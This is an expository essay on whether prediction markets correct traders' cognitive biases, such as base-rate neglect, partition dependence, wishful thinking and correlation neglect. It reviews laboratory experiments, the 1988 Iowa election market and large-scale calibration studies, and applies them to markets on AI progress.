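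The error that remains in a market price can depend on which traders value the asset most. Suppose that 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that a taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but many people answer 80% because they neglect the base rate. Suppose also that people can trade an asset that pays $1 if the taxi was blue, but can't sell shares they do not own, a rule in many laboratory markets. Traders who value the asset at 41 cents can't push the price any lower once they have sold their shares. The traders who value it at 80 cents end up with the shares, and competition among them keeps the price near 80 cents.

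An asset that pays if the taxi was green should be priced much more accurately. The correct traders value it at 59 cents and the others at 20, so the correct traders buy the shares and the price ends up about right. The same traders, with the same bias, would price the opposite asset 39 points too high.

Moser, Ganguly and Kagel (1994), in *The effects of biases in probability judgments on market prices*, ran markets of both types. When biased traders had the highest expected payoffs, they kept trading, their bias persisted, and prices were biased. When unbiased traders had the highest expected payoffs, prices moved toward the correct value, but less than the taxi example would suggest, and remained closer to the biased value overall.

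The same economists, Ganguly, Kagel and Moser, then tested whether presentation mattered in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?* (2000). They gave some markets a problem as a story and others an equivalent problem with balls and bingo cages. People neglected base rates in both, but more with the story. With the story, prices followed the traders who valued the asset most, and were strongly biased when those traders were biased. With the cages, prices followed the highest valuation much less closely, and were closer to the biased value only when most traders were biased. Forecasting questions about AI are much more like the stories than the cages.

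Unlike in these laboratory markets, a trader in a real prediction market who thinks a price is too high can buy No shares, which has the same effect as selling shares one does not own. If "blue" cost 80 cents and "green" 59, buying No on both would cost 61 cents and pay $1 whatever the colour. The lecture notes *CS269I* explain that traders quickly exploit such opportunities, so the prices of a complete set of outcomes add up to almost exactly $1. But prices that add up to $1 can still be wrong, as they could be with blue at 80 cents and green at 20. Traders who are right can buy No to bet against the inflated price, and how far they lower it depends on their money and confidence.

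In 2004, the economists Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt published a well-known experiment based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Participants traded assets whose value depended on this choice, and prices matched the correct odds in markets with at least two traders who understood the problem. In markets where all the traders made the usual mistake, prices reflected the wrong odds.

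Correcting the price takes two traders who value the asset correctly, because they have to compete for it. A single such trader can buy an asset worth 67 cents for slightly more than the 50 cents everyone else would pay, and has no reason to offer more. Two such traders outbid each other until the price approaches 67 cents. In a later set of laboratory markets, traders reasoned in different ways, and many stopped responding to prices. Mispricing was smaller when more traders still responded, at least in markets where the group as a whole faced no risk.

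The Monty Hall problem also has a provable answer, so a trader who solves it can be confident. A trader who believes that others underestimate AI progress has no such proof and has to consider whether the others are better informed. That makes it risky to conclude from Monty Hall markets that two good forecasters can correct the price in a market on AI progress.

### How the outcomes are divided

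People who divide probability among *N* listed outcomes tend to start from an equal split and adjust too little, which pulls each judgment toward 1/*N*. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a theory of how people form such judgments, gives an example about the weather. When people judge how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, they think of two outcomes and tend toward one half. If the question is how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven outcomes and tend toward one seventh. The pull is stronger when people know less about the subject.

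In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested whether this bias, called partition dependence, affects prices. In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so everyone saw three contracts. The Journalist's Resource summary of the paper gives the prices for the temperature in Münster. In the group whose lowest ranges were merged, contracts on 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and on 24 degrees or more traded at averages of 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85. In the group whose highest ranges were merged, the single contract on 20 degrees or more traded at 0.707.

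Averaged over all the events, splitting a range in two raised its total price by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. These are large effects. If traders had ignored everything they knew and priced the three contracts equally, the split range would have cost two thirds and the merged one a third, a gap of 0.333. A simple formula for the bias is

price = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *k*/*N*,

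where *p* is the probability traders would give without the bias, *k* is the number of contracts that cover the event, *N* is the total number of contracts, and *w* is the weight traders put on an equal split. The gap in this experiment is then *w*/3, so *w* comes out at 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather.

The experiment does not show which price was more accurate. In the Münster case, the formula gives a *w* of 0.43 and a *p* of about 99%, which would make both totals too low and the higher one closer to what traders thought. Splitting an event raises its total price but does not always make it less accurate.

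The researchers found the same pattern outside short laboratory sessions, in a 2006 game where 456 players traded on basketball and football results for several weeks. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes one question where some players saw separate contracts on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 playoff games and 8 to 11 games, and others saw a single contract on 4 to 11. The players' probabilities for split ranges added up to more than their probability for the merged range, by a median of 20 points in basketball and 15 points in football.

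Two sets of real markets gave weaker but consistent evidence. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran 153 markets on economic statistics, which predicted the figures adequately but leaned toward equal prices for all ranges. In 6.3 million racehorse starts from 1992 to 2001, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran, as expected if their estimates were pulled toward 1/*N*. Nobody assigned the ranges or the races at random, and each result has other possible explanations, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative explains all four studies. The bank markets are the most relevant to AI forecasting because they show the pattern among professionals with money at stake.

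The effect matters for markets on the date of an AI milestone. Suppose unbiased traders would give a 40% chance that the milestone arrives before 2030. The following table uses the formula with *w* at 0.45, the lowest of the three laboratory values.

| Contracts listed | Share covering "before 2030" | Total price of "before 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No: before 2030 | 1 of 2 | about 45% |
| Before 2030; 2030–2039; 2040 or later | 1 of 3 | 37% |
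| 2027; 2028; 2029; 2030–2039; 2040 or later | 3 of 5 | 49% |
| Before 2030; 2030–2034; 2035–2039; 2040–2049; 2050 or later | 1 of 5 | 31% |

The price of "before 2030" varies by 18 points across the four lists, although nobody's view of AI has changed. Splitting that period into individual years raises its total price, and splitting the later dates lowers it. The effect may be much smaller in a real market. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four older studies of individual judgment with 603 Americans and largely confirmed the effect, but found it weaker. With *w* at 0.1, the prices for the four lists range only from 38% to 42%.

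To detect the problem, a reader can compare the total price of the 2027, 2028 and 2029 contracts in one market with the price of a single "before 2030" contract in another market with the same resolution rules. Checking that the contracts add up to 100% won't reveal it, because all four lists do. Traders could profit from any gap between the two markets by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one, but they don't always do so. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) found persistent mismatches between the prices of logically related contracts. When there is no second market, a reader can at least count the contracts. If three of five cover the early years and their total is close to 60%, part of that figure may come from how the list divides the years.

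If each deadline had its own yes-or-no contract, the bias would instead pull every price toward 50%, raising the price of a very early deadline and lowering that of a late one. Prices would then imply more uncertainty about the date than traders feel.

### Wishful bets that other traders misread

Partition dependence begins in individual judgments and carries over into prices, but Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, found a bias that trading created. Earlier experiments had shown that people bet more on outcomes they want, but gave little evidence that they think those outcomes are more likely.

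Seybert and Bloomfield divided 32 students into eight groups of four. Each group traded securities worth $50 in laboratory money plus two random numbers between −25 and 25. Two traders knew one number and two knew the other, so they could work out the value by watching one another trade. For eight of the securities, all four traders received a bonus if the value was high and a penalty if it was low. For another eight, the payments were reversed. The payments depended only on the true value, which trading could not change. A cautious trader should even have wanted fewer shares when a high value already meant a bonus, to reduce risk.

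But closing prices and traders' estimates after trading were higher when everybody wanted a high value. A trader who saw others buying concluded that they had high numbers, when they were buying partly because they wanted a high value.

A second experiment tested this explanation with decks of cards. One group knew the proportion of winning cards in each deck. They accurately estimated the chance of drawing one but bet more when they wanted the card. Other people had to infer the proportion. Those who saw only the first group's bets overestimated the chance of drawing the desirable card, but those who saw only the first group's stated probabilities did not. The estimates of people who saw both fell in between.

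Prediction markets are at a disadvantage to scored polls here because traders mainly see bets, while poll participants see probabilities. Bets can still convey useful information. In an earlier experiment that Seybert and Bloomfield describe, four traders priced the answers to almanac questions, and the prices were more accurate than even the best individual. Traders took the size of a trade as a sign of confidence, which gave the best-informed people more influence. If large trades instead reflect strong wishes, treating them as a sign of confidence makes the price less accurate.

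When traders want opposite outcomes, their biases largely cancel, as the bets of rival supporters did in the Iowa election market of 1988. Seybert and Bloomfield expect less cancelling in financial markets because nearly everyone wants the economy to grow. For AI, the amount of cancelling probably depends on the question. Investors in AI companies may hope for rapid progress while other traders fear it, but very few people in either group would want a catastrophe.

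### News counted twice

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container from computer signals that were noisy but right on average. In one example, four computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw these four numbers. Others saw the 12 and three reports that each averaged it with one of the other numbers, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants knew how the reports worked, so they could recover the original numbers and also reach 7.75. Those who simply averaged the four figures they saw got 9.9, because the 12 was included in all of them.

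Many participants treated the reports as independent. Raising the payments for accuracy did not reduce this mistake, and people with lower scores on measures of cognitive ability made it more often. Even with a very large number of reports, the simple average ends up halfway between the first computer's number and the truth, so it keeps half of that computer's error. Someone who separated the reports correctly would have almost no error left.

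In the market version, participants traded assets worth the true number. Prices rose above both the correct value and the prices in control markets with independent signals when the first signal was too high, and fell below both when it was too low. Traders who made the mistake bought too much when prices were high and very little when they were low, and earned less money. There were still too few correct trades to remove the bias from prices.

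This kind of error is easy to miss in a platform's record because the first signal is as likely to be too high as too low. Most traders make the same error on any one question, but the errors average zero over many questions. A fixed shift up or down in every forecast would not help. Moving forecasts back toward what people believed before the news would correct the error, but the common practice of moving combined forecasts away from 50% could make it worse.

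Enke and Zimmermann also showed participants two newspaper articles about linked forecasts of German economic growth, and participants again gave the repeated information too much weight. Traders could easily make the same mistake when several outlets report the same AI benchmark result.

### Small markets and short sessions

The number of traders without a given bias varies a lot between small markets. Suppose one person in ten is free of the bias and correction takes two such people, as it did in the Monty Hall markets. A random group of four has a 5% chance of including at least two, and a group of twelve has a 34% chance. A group of a hundred is nearly certain to include them. Laboratory markets may therefore make correction look too rare. In a large market, though, two unbiased traders are unlikely to have enough money to set the price.

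Trading experience also helps. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003), in *Bubbles and Experience*, ran markets of six people and varied how many had traded before. Bubbles were less common even when only some of the six had experience. Later work suggests that this holds only while the market's basic conditions stay the same, and that does not describe AI well.

Traders also need a reason to act on what they know. In *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets*, prices stayed too high even though half the participants realised they were. *Beauty is in the Eye of the Other Beholders* (Schoenberg, 2007) reports a possible explanation from Camerer and Ernst Fehr, which is that well-informed investors correct a price when they profit by doing the opposite of what others do, but worsen the error when they profit by doing the same. A contract that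 pays out next month rewards traders for betting against a wrong price, but on one that resolves in 2040, a trader may earn more by guessing what others will pay for it next year.

These experiments lack several features of real markets. Choo and colleagues gave every trader new shares and a new loan each round and paid them for one round at random, so accurate traders could not build up wealth and influence. Participants had minutes rather than weeks to study a question, and specialists who noticed a mistake could not join to trade on it. Real markets may therefore correct more biases. The use of students is probably a smaller problem, since Choo and colleagues cite evidence that students and businesspeople behave similarly in laboratory markets.

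The laboratory is also unusually favourable to correction because experimenters often reveal the answer within minutes, and traders can then apply what they learned to another question of the same kind. Traders on AI questions may wait months for an answer, and by then the next question may concern a different kind of system. The experiments also differ in their trading rules, assets and participants, so it is hard to tell whether a market removed a bias because of the kind of bias or because of the set-up. For this reason, a later experiment tested fifteen biases with the same betting procedure.

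## An experiment on which biases betting filters out

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, ran an online experiment in June 2021 with 2,153 participants. Laboratory studies of bias usually make everyone answer, whereas people in a market can bet little or nothing if they doubt themselves. Enke and colleagues wanted to know how much of each bias this self-selection removes. It should remove a lot if people who make a mistake tend to feel less sure than others, and very little if they feel just as sure.

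### Fifteen problems, three ways to combine the answers

Each participant solved 15 short problems in random order, each a simple version of a problem that many people get wrong. The wording comes from the working-paper version, Enke, Graeber and Oprea's *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate* (2022). Five of the problems matter most here.

| Bias | Problem | Correct answer | Common mistake |
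|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimating compound growth | What is a $100 stock worth after 20 years of 5% growth a year? | $265 | $200 |
| Too few steps of reasoning | Pick two numbers from 0 to 100 whose average is as close as possible to two thirds of either one | 0 and 0 | Numbers above 0 |
| Base-rate neglect | 10% of bikes are defective, and a machine misclassifies 25% of bikes. It flags a bike. How likely is a defect? | 25% | 75% |
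| Correlation neglect (counting shared evidence twice) | Ann guesses that a bucket weighs 70. Charlie reports 40, the average of Ann's guess and Bob's. What is the best estimate? | 40 | 55 |
| Winner's curse | How much should you offer for a company whose value only the seller knows? | 20 | More than 20 |

In the last problem, a company is worth either 20 or 120 points to the seller and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The seller accepts any offer at or above the company's value to them. An offer of 20 succeeds only when the company is worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer, so the buyer gains 10. An offer of 70 also succeeds only in that case, and the buyer loses 40. People who bid too much overlook what they could infer about the company's value from the seller's acceptance.

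After each problem, 387 of the participants bet on their own answers in groups of ten. Everyone had 100 points and chose how many to stake on being right. The betting was parimutuel, as at a racetrack: the people who were right shared all the money staked, in proportion to their bets. If *bᵢ* is person *i*'s bet, and *xᵢ* is 1 if their answer was correct and 0 otherwise, the price of the correct answer is the money bet on it divided by all the money bet:

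price = Σ*xᵢbᵢ* / Σ*bᵢ*.

If everybody bets the same amount, the price is simply the share of people who answered correctly. If only those people bet, it is 100%. Enke and colleagues call the difference between the price and that share institutional filtering, and it works out to

filtering = Σ*xᵢ*(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / (*N* *b̄*),

where *b̄* is the average bet and *N* the number of people. Filtering is positive when people who answered correctly bet more than average, and negative when they bet less.

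Another 323 participants took part in an auction. The five highest bidders in each group of ten paid their bids, and each received 100 points if their own answer was right. A further 337 voted in committees. Each member could cast up to 100 votes for their own answer, and all members earned the same amount, based on the share of votes for the correct answer. A member who doubted their answer did better by casting no votes. Another 334 people only stated how likely their answer was to be the best one. In a smaller set of groups, 314 people stated their confidence and then bet, bid or voted. The remaining participants took part in checks of the method.

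### How much betting helped

In the betting groups, 29% of answers were correct. People bet 64.8 points on average when they were right and 47.4 when they were wrong. The pooled price of the correct answer is therefore

(0.29 × 64.8) / (0.29 × 64.8 + 0.71 × 47.4) ≈ 36%.

Betting raised the weight on the correct answer by about 7 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the money was still on wrong answers. Committees did slightly worse, raising the correct answer's vote share from 28% to about 33%. Paying people twice as much per point did not significantly change how often they were right or how closely their bets tracked their accuracy.

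The average covers large differences between biases. Betting, auctions and committees all strongly filtered the errors in the compound-growth and two-number problems, but they hardly filtered base-rate neglect or correlation neglect. For compound growth, the correlation between the size of people's bets and whether they were right was 0.49. In the company problem it was −0.12, so people who made the mistake tended to bet more, and betting made the result worse.

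As a simplified case, suppose 30% of people answer correctly and the standard deviation of bets is 70% of the average bet. By the filtering formula, a correlation of 0.49 raises the price of the correct answer to about 46%, so most of the money is still on wrong answers even though betting filters this bias well. A correlation of zero leaves the price at 30%, and a correlation of −0.12 lowers it to about 26%.

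The three institutions mostly removed the same errors. Across the 15 problems, the correlations between their improvements ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. This suggests that filtering depends largely on the bias. The set-ups were very similar, though, since participants in all three moved a slider from 0 to 100.

The company result is less certain than the others. In the working paper's chart for the 105 people who stated their confidence before betting, the company problem was one of the three that improved most. The compound-growth and two-number problems were among the most improved in both sets of betting groups.

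### Why some errors survive

Enke and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that filtering would depend on the confidence-performance correlation, which measures how far the people who get a problem right are also the ones who feel sure. Their model assumes that a person with probability *pᵢ* of being right has confidence *cᵢ* = *α* + *βpᵢ*, and bets in proportion to it. Putting these bets into the filtering formula gives

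filtering = *β* × Var(*p*) / *c̄*,

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the *pᵢ* in the group and *c̄* is average confidence. If *β* is zero, people who are likely to be right are no more confident than anyone else, and the price equals the plain share of correct answers. If *β* is negative, betting makes the bias worse.

General overconfidence raises *c̄* but has much less effect on the price. People who only stated their confidence averaged 76% when they were right and 64% when they were wrong. With 29% of answers correct, bets proportional to those averages would have produced a price of about 33%. If everyone had been 10 points more confident, the price would have been about 32%, because bets on right and wrong answers would both have grown.

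The actual price of 36% was higher because bets differed more than stated confidence did. Some of this variation probably reflects caution. A bettor who cares only about average winnings should stake everything whenever their confidence is above the price, and even the people who were wrong were 64% confident on average. If everyone had bet this way and expected a price near 36%, most would have staked all 100 points, and the price would have fallen toward 29%.

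The confidence-performance correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across the 15 problems. It was lowest for a question about a person who scores 140 on an IQ test. Their true IQ is probably lower, because a very high score is partly luck, but people who missed this were slightly more confident than those who saw it. The correlation was highest for a question about whether a fair coin is "due" to land on tails after three heads. It was negative for six problems, but clearly different from zero for only two of those. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the confidence data produced as much variation between problems.

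These correlations predicted filtering well. Across the 15 problems, they correlated with filtering at 0.76 when one group stated its confidence and different groups bet, bid or voted. The figure was 0.93 when the same people did both tasks, and about 0.9 in each of the three institutions separately. The true figure could lie between 0.76 and 0.93. Using different people adds sampling error, which lowers the estimate, while people who have just stated their confidence may bet to match it, which could raise the estimate. Randomly dropping two problems never took the lower estimate below 0.61.

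Average overconfidence predicted filtering poorly, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.32, neither significantly different from zero. The experiment used only 15 problems, so a moderate effect is still possible. A correlation of −0.34 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.7 to 0.2. But average overconfidence was a worse predictor than the confidence-performance correlation.

The explanation fits base-rate neglect less well. Among people who only stated their confidence, its correlation between confidence and performance was one of the higher ones of the 15, yet betting barely filtered it out. Among people who both stated their confidence and made a choice, its correlation was one of the lowest. The evidence that betting barely filters out base-rate neglect is therefore better than the evidence about why.

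Enke and colleagues suggest that people are worst at noticing an error when a wrong answer feels obvious. They checked this on nine problems by looking at how many people gave the same wrong answer. In the bucket problem, about half of all responses were the same, and confidence had almost no relation to being right. For compound growth and the two-number problem, responses were more scattered, and people who were right were more confident. People who can't work out compound interest often know they can't, but averaging 70 and 40 feels like solving the problem. The researchers call this result tentative, and the pattern has exceptions.

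In November 2021, 38 economists, most of them working on behavioral or experimental economics, forecast the effect of the auction on seven of the problems. The researchers told them what share of people had answered each problem correctly and asked them to predict the share among the auction winners. The economists ranked the problems reasonably well but overestimated both the improvement and the confidence gap between people who were right and people who were wrong. They also expected the biases to differ less from one another than the biases actually did. Economists who assume that a market will remove a bias, without measuring how confident the biased people are, may well expect too much from the market.

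### What a single round leaves out

Participants placed one bet on each problem without seeing a price and could not revise it. To isolate self-selection, Enke and colleagues excluded learning from feedback, arbitrage (profiting from inconsistent prices) and changes in wealth. They chose 15 problems that have a definite answer and that many people get wrong, so the set is not representative of everyday judgments. They left out wishful thinking and other errors caused by motivation. Real markets could correct biases better than the experiment did, because accurate traders gain money and influence as questions resolve.

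Betting filters out a bias only if the traders who hold it lose their share of the wealth, which is not guaranteed. In theory, biased traders can survive if they invest more of their wealth than unbiased ones, because their holdings then grow even though they choose worse. Kendall and Oprea (2018) tested this in the laboratory in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*. Participants divided their wealth between spending and two securities whose value depended on a hard reasoning problem. Most formed badly biased beliefs and also spent too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs spent close to the best amount, so their share of the wealth should grow over time. This is good evidence that repeated markets correct bias, but it comes from one kind of problem.

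Some markets give biased people more influence from the start. *Fishing for fools* (Malmendier and Szeidl 2020) analyzes an auction in which an item is worth the same to every buyer, but some overestimate its value. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, two such buyers are enough to set the price too high. The paper also compares eBay auctions of board games with fixed-price listings of the same games. Only 17% of bidders offered more than the fixed price, but 43% of auctions ended above it. That is close to the 41% probability that at least two of eight randomly drawn bidders belong to that 17%.

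A prediction market is less exposed to this than an ordinary auction, because traders who think a price is too high can buy No. But people still choose which questions to trade on. If people with the strongest views about AI are more likely to trade on AI questions, their errors will have a disproportionate effect on the price, unless errors in the other direction cancel them.

### What this suggests for AI questions

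Enke and colleagues did not study forecasts of AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. If the results carry over, betting should reduce mistakes about compounding but do little to correct the neglect of base rates or shared sources.

The case is strongest for compounding, which had one of the largest improvements in all three institutions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI capabilities as doubling about every seven months. Someone who sees a score rise from 1 to 2 in seven months and expects it to gain 1 every seven months will predict 5 at 28 months from the start, but steady doubling gives 16. If people who make that mistake are less sure of themselves, they should bet less, and the price should move toward 16.

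But the laboratory problem included the growth rate, while AI forecasters have to estimate it. Those who start from a rate that is too low have no obvious reason to feel unsure, so betting may filter out the arithmetic mistake but not errors in the estimated rate.

Evidence from a real market on whether betting corrects for base rates is mixed. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own plans, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The plans succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points in markets on outside events, such as elections and technology releases. During the first day of trading, other users sold the outside events down toward the rate at which such things usually happen, but they did not do this for personal goals. Much of the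 correction in the personal markets came late and from the person whose plan it was, whose orders accounted for 38% of the movement toward the outcome.

This supports the laboratory result in that traders who could have profited from using base rates often didn't use them. But the markets were small, with a median of nine traders besides the creator, and the overpricing was absent when the question named something the person would not want. Traders may have been responding to a hopeful plan, or may have lacked information about a stranger. The result for outside events is more relevant to AI. It suggests that traders use familiar base rates, such as that most proposed events don't happen by their deadline, but few traders are likely to know how quickly scores rose on earlier AI tests.

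Shared sources may cause more trouble as AI systems begin to trade. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of one small language model trade against a market maker that used the logarithmic scoring rule. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

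*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is that correlation. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%). Accurate copies could build up money over 50 questions, but this did not help, because the copies tended to be wrong together. They were also nearly all 90% to 100% confident, so the size of a bet said little about who was right. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation, and the researchers used models much weaker than the best current ones.

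Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three such models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Human traders who consult the same few models may adopt the same errors and become unjustifiably confident in them.

### How to test it

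Enke and colleagues recommend that anyone who studies a bias also ask participants how sure they are that their answer is the best one. Researchers could do the same for AI forecasting by giving short problems with exact answers to people who trade on AI questions or enter AI tournaments. One problem might ask what level a measure will reach in 28 months if it doubles every seven months. Another might describe four news reports that all rest on the same two test results, and ask for the best estimate. The correlation between confidence and correctness on each problem would show which mistakes betting is likely to filter out in this group. Researchers should not assume that experts are more confident when they are right. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.056, not distinguishable from zero, between experts'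 confidence and the correctness of their judgments of research.

The experiment has to compare people answering the same question. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had AI models bet on whether other models would solve math and logic problems. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and bets of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time. But the models could bet more on easy problems and on strong solvers, so these results don't necessarily show that they knew when they were right and the other bettors were wrong. A bettor needs that knowledge to correct a price.

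Researchers also need to check that confident forecasters bet more. Enke and colleagues found that they do, with a correlation of 0.85 between confidence and bets in grouped data. The relationship varies among AI traders. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for an agent that used the model Grok and −0.20 for one that used Claude. The Claude agent staked more on low-confidence bets against the market, which tended to lose.

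For real forecasts, researchers could ask people for a probability and how confident they are that it will score better than the group's median forecast, then compare that confidence with the scores once the questions resolve. They would need to do this separately for questions that depend mainly on growth rates, on base rates and on repeated reports. Manifold's public record of orders would allow a similar test with bets, if researchers adjusted for how much money each trader had. Either test needs many independent outcomes, because if confident forecasters mostly expect fast progress, one strong model release can make them all look skilled.

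## How well calibrated real prediction markets are

The Iowa Presidential Stock Market of 1988 is a good case for studying whether months of real trading correct more bias than a single round of betting, because its organisers logged every bid and trade and surveyed the traders. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) analysed it in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*.

### Biased traders and an accurate price

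The organisers admitted only members of the University of Iowa, in order to stay within state gambling law. Traders paid $2.50 for a bundle of four shares, one each in George Bush, Michael Dukakis, Jesse Jackson and the rest of the field, and could then trade the shares separately. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the vote. A price of $1.25 therefore implied a forecast of 50% of the vote.

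The market attracted 192 traders, who invested $4,967 in total. On the eve of the election, prices implied 53.2% of the vote for Bush and 45.2% for Dukakis. They received 53.2% and 45.4%. Counting only votes for these two candidates, the market's forecast was a Bush lead of 8.1 points, and the actual lead was 7.9. The final polls of six national organisations put the lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points. Those polls were a few days older, but the market's average forecast over the same days, about 7 points, was still closer to the actual lead than any of them.

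The traders were not objective. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis supporters thought Dukakis had done better, compared with 22% of Bush supporters. They also traded on their impressions of the debates. After the first debate, people who thought Bush had won raised Bush's share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and people who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters who traded bought more Bush shares than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters.

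Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for the accurate price. They rejected luck because six of the seven election markets they ran afterwards also did well. The exception, a market on a 1990 Senate race in Illinois, attracted little interest. They also rejected the idea that opposite biases had cancelled out, because Bush supporters held only 49.7% of the market's value by election day and Bush won by nearly eight points. They preferred the explanation that a small group of unbiased marginal traders had set the price.

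The researchers counted someone as a marginal trader if, on at least three days between 18 October and 7 November, they had an unfilled order within two cents of the last trade or somebody accepted one of their orders. There were 22 marginal traders, 11% of the total. The researchers left out one man who met the definition only because he had sold everything to buy worthless Jackson shares, as a message to Jackson. The marginal traders had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the others, and their median annual return was 9.6%, compared with zero.

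The 22 marginal traders' returns are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because people who post orders and wait usually get slightly better prices than people who accept them. The evidence that these traders were unbiased is even weaker. Among the other traders, Bush supporters as a group bought a net 1.2 Bush shares a day and Dukakis supporters sold a net 1.5, a gap of 2.7 shares. Among the marginal traders the gap was 0.6, which isn't distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error runs from about −4 to 5, so the gap could be as large as everyone else's. For Dukakis shares, the marginal traders' gap was 2.5 shares a day in the biased direction, compared with 3.0 for the others.

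Cancellation also deserves more credit than Forsythe and colleagues gave it. Their objection would hold if people just bought the candidate they supported. But suppose Bush supporters expected Bush to get 58% of the vote, Dukakis supporters expected Bush to get 48%, and the right figure was 53%. If the two groups had equal amounts of money, their average belief would be exactly right, as it would be whenever their errors were equal and opposite. In the Iowa market, the money was split almost evenly between the two groups. The market shows that a price can be accurate when most traders are biased, but their biases pointed in opposite directions, so it offers little evidence about a bias that all traders share.

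Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) reviewed later election markets in *Wishes, expectations and actions* and found the same mix of wishful traders and accurate prices. Across 106 contracts in 20 markets, the final price missed the vote or seat share by an average of 2.39 points, and by 1.75 points in the four largest North American markets. They still favoured the marginal-trader explanation but acknowledged that they had not tested it directly. They also ran a laboratory market in which traders wanted certain outcomes, and the wishes seemed to inflate all prices by the same proportion. Relative prices stayed close to the correct ones, so dividing each price by the total would still have given a good forecast.

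### Does more money help?

Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes work by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors, who attribute the accuracy of Polymarket's prices to about 3% of its traders. The other traders in effect pay for that accuracy with their losses. Theory predicts this pattern when money flows from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

It is less clear whether larger markets are more accurate. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross cite an analysis of 16 American vote-share markets in which errors were smaller where trading volume was higher. But people may trade more on races that are easy to call. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, tried to separate these explanations on Polymarket by following traders' winnings. If two traders bet on opposite sides of an election, and one also bets on New York weather and the other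 on basketball, the result gives one of them extra cash more or less by luck. Winners spend much of that cash in the kinds of market they already trade, so some markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to how hard their questions are.

Decker found that the extra money did not change prices in the short run, and so did not change accuracy. The windfall went to people who already had an opinion on the question, and it gave them no new reason to doubt it. A market might still become more accurate over time if the chance of larger profits led people to invest in better forecasts, but the result suggests that a bias won't necessarily disappear as soon as a platform grows.

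### A million resolved questions

Iowa's contracts forecast vote shares, which researchers can compare directly with the result. To check contracts that pay $1 or nothing, they need many questions. The largest collection so far comes from Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, who released a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, and then published their results in *PNAS* in October 2026. They used 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

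Overall, prices were close to the actual frequencies of events. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, prices were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy improved after that, mostly because traders became better at telling which events would happen.

Decker objects that calibration is a poor standard, since forecasts can be calibrated and still give no clue which events are more likely. To measure the two qualities separately, Decker splits the Brier score into three parts. If *f* is the probability stated for a group of questions, *o* is how often events in that group happened, and *ō* is how often all the events happened, then

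Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The Brier score, where lower is better, equals calibration error, minus a measure of how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term that depends only on the questions. Suppose half of a set of events will happen. A market that prices them all at 50% scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If it later prices half of them at 90% and half at 10%, and events in each group happen at those rates, it scores 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. Both sets of prices are perfectly calibrated, so a market can be calibrated early even when its forecasts could still improve a lot.

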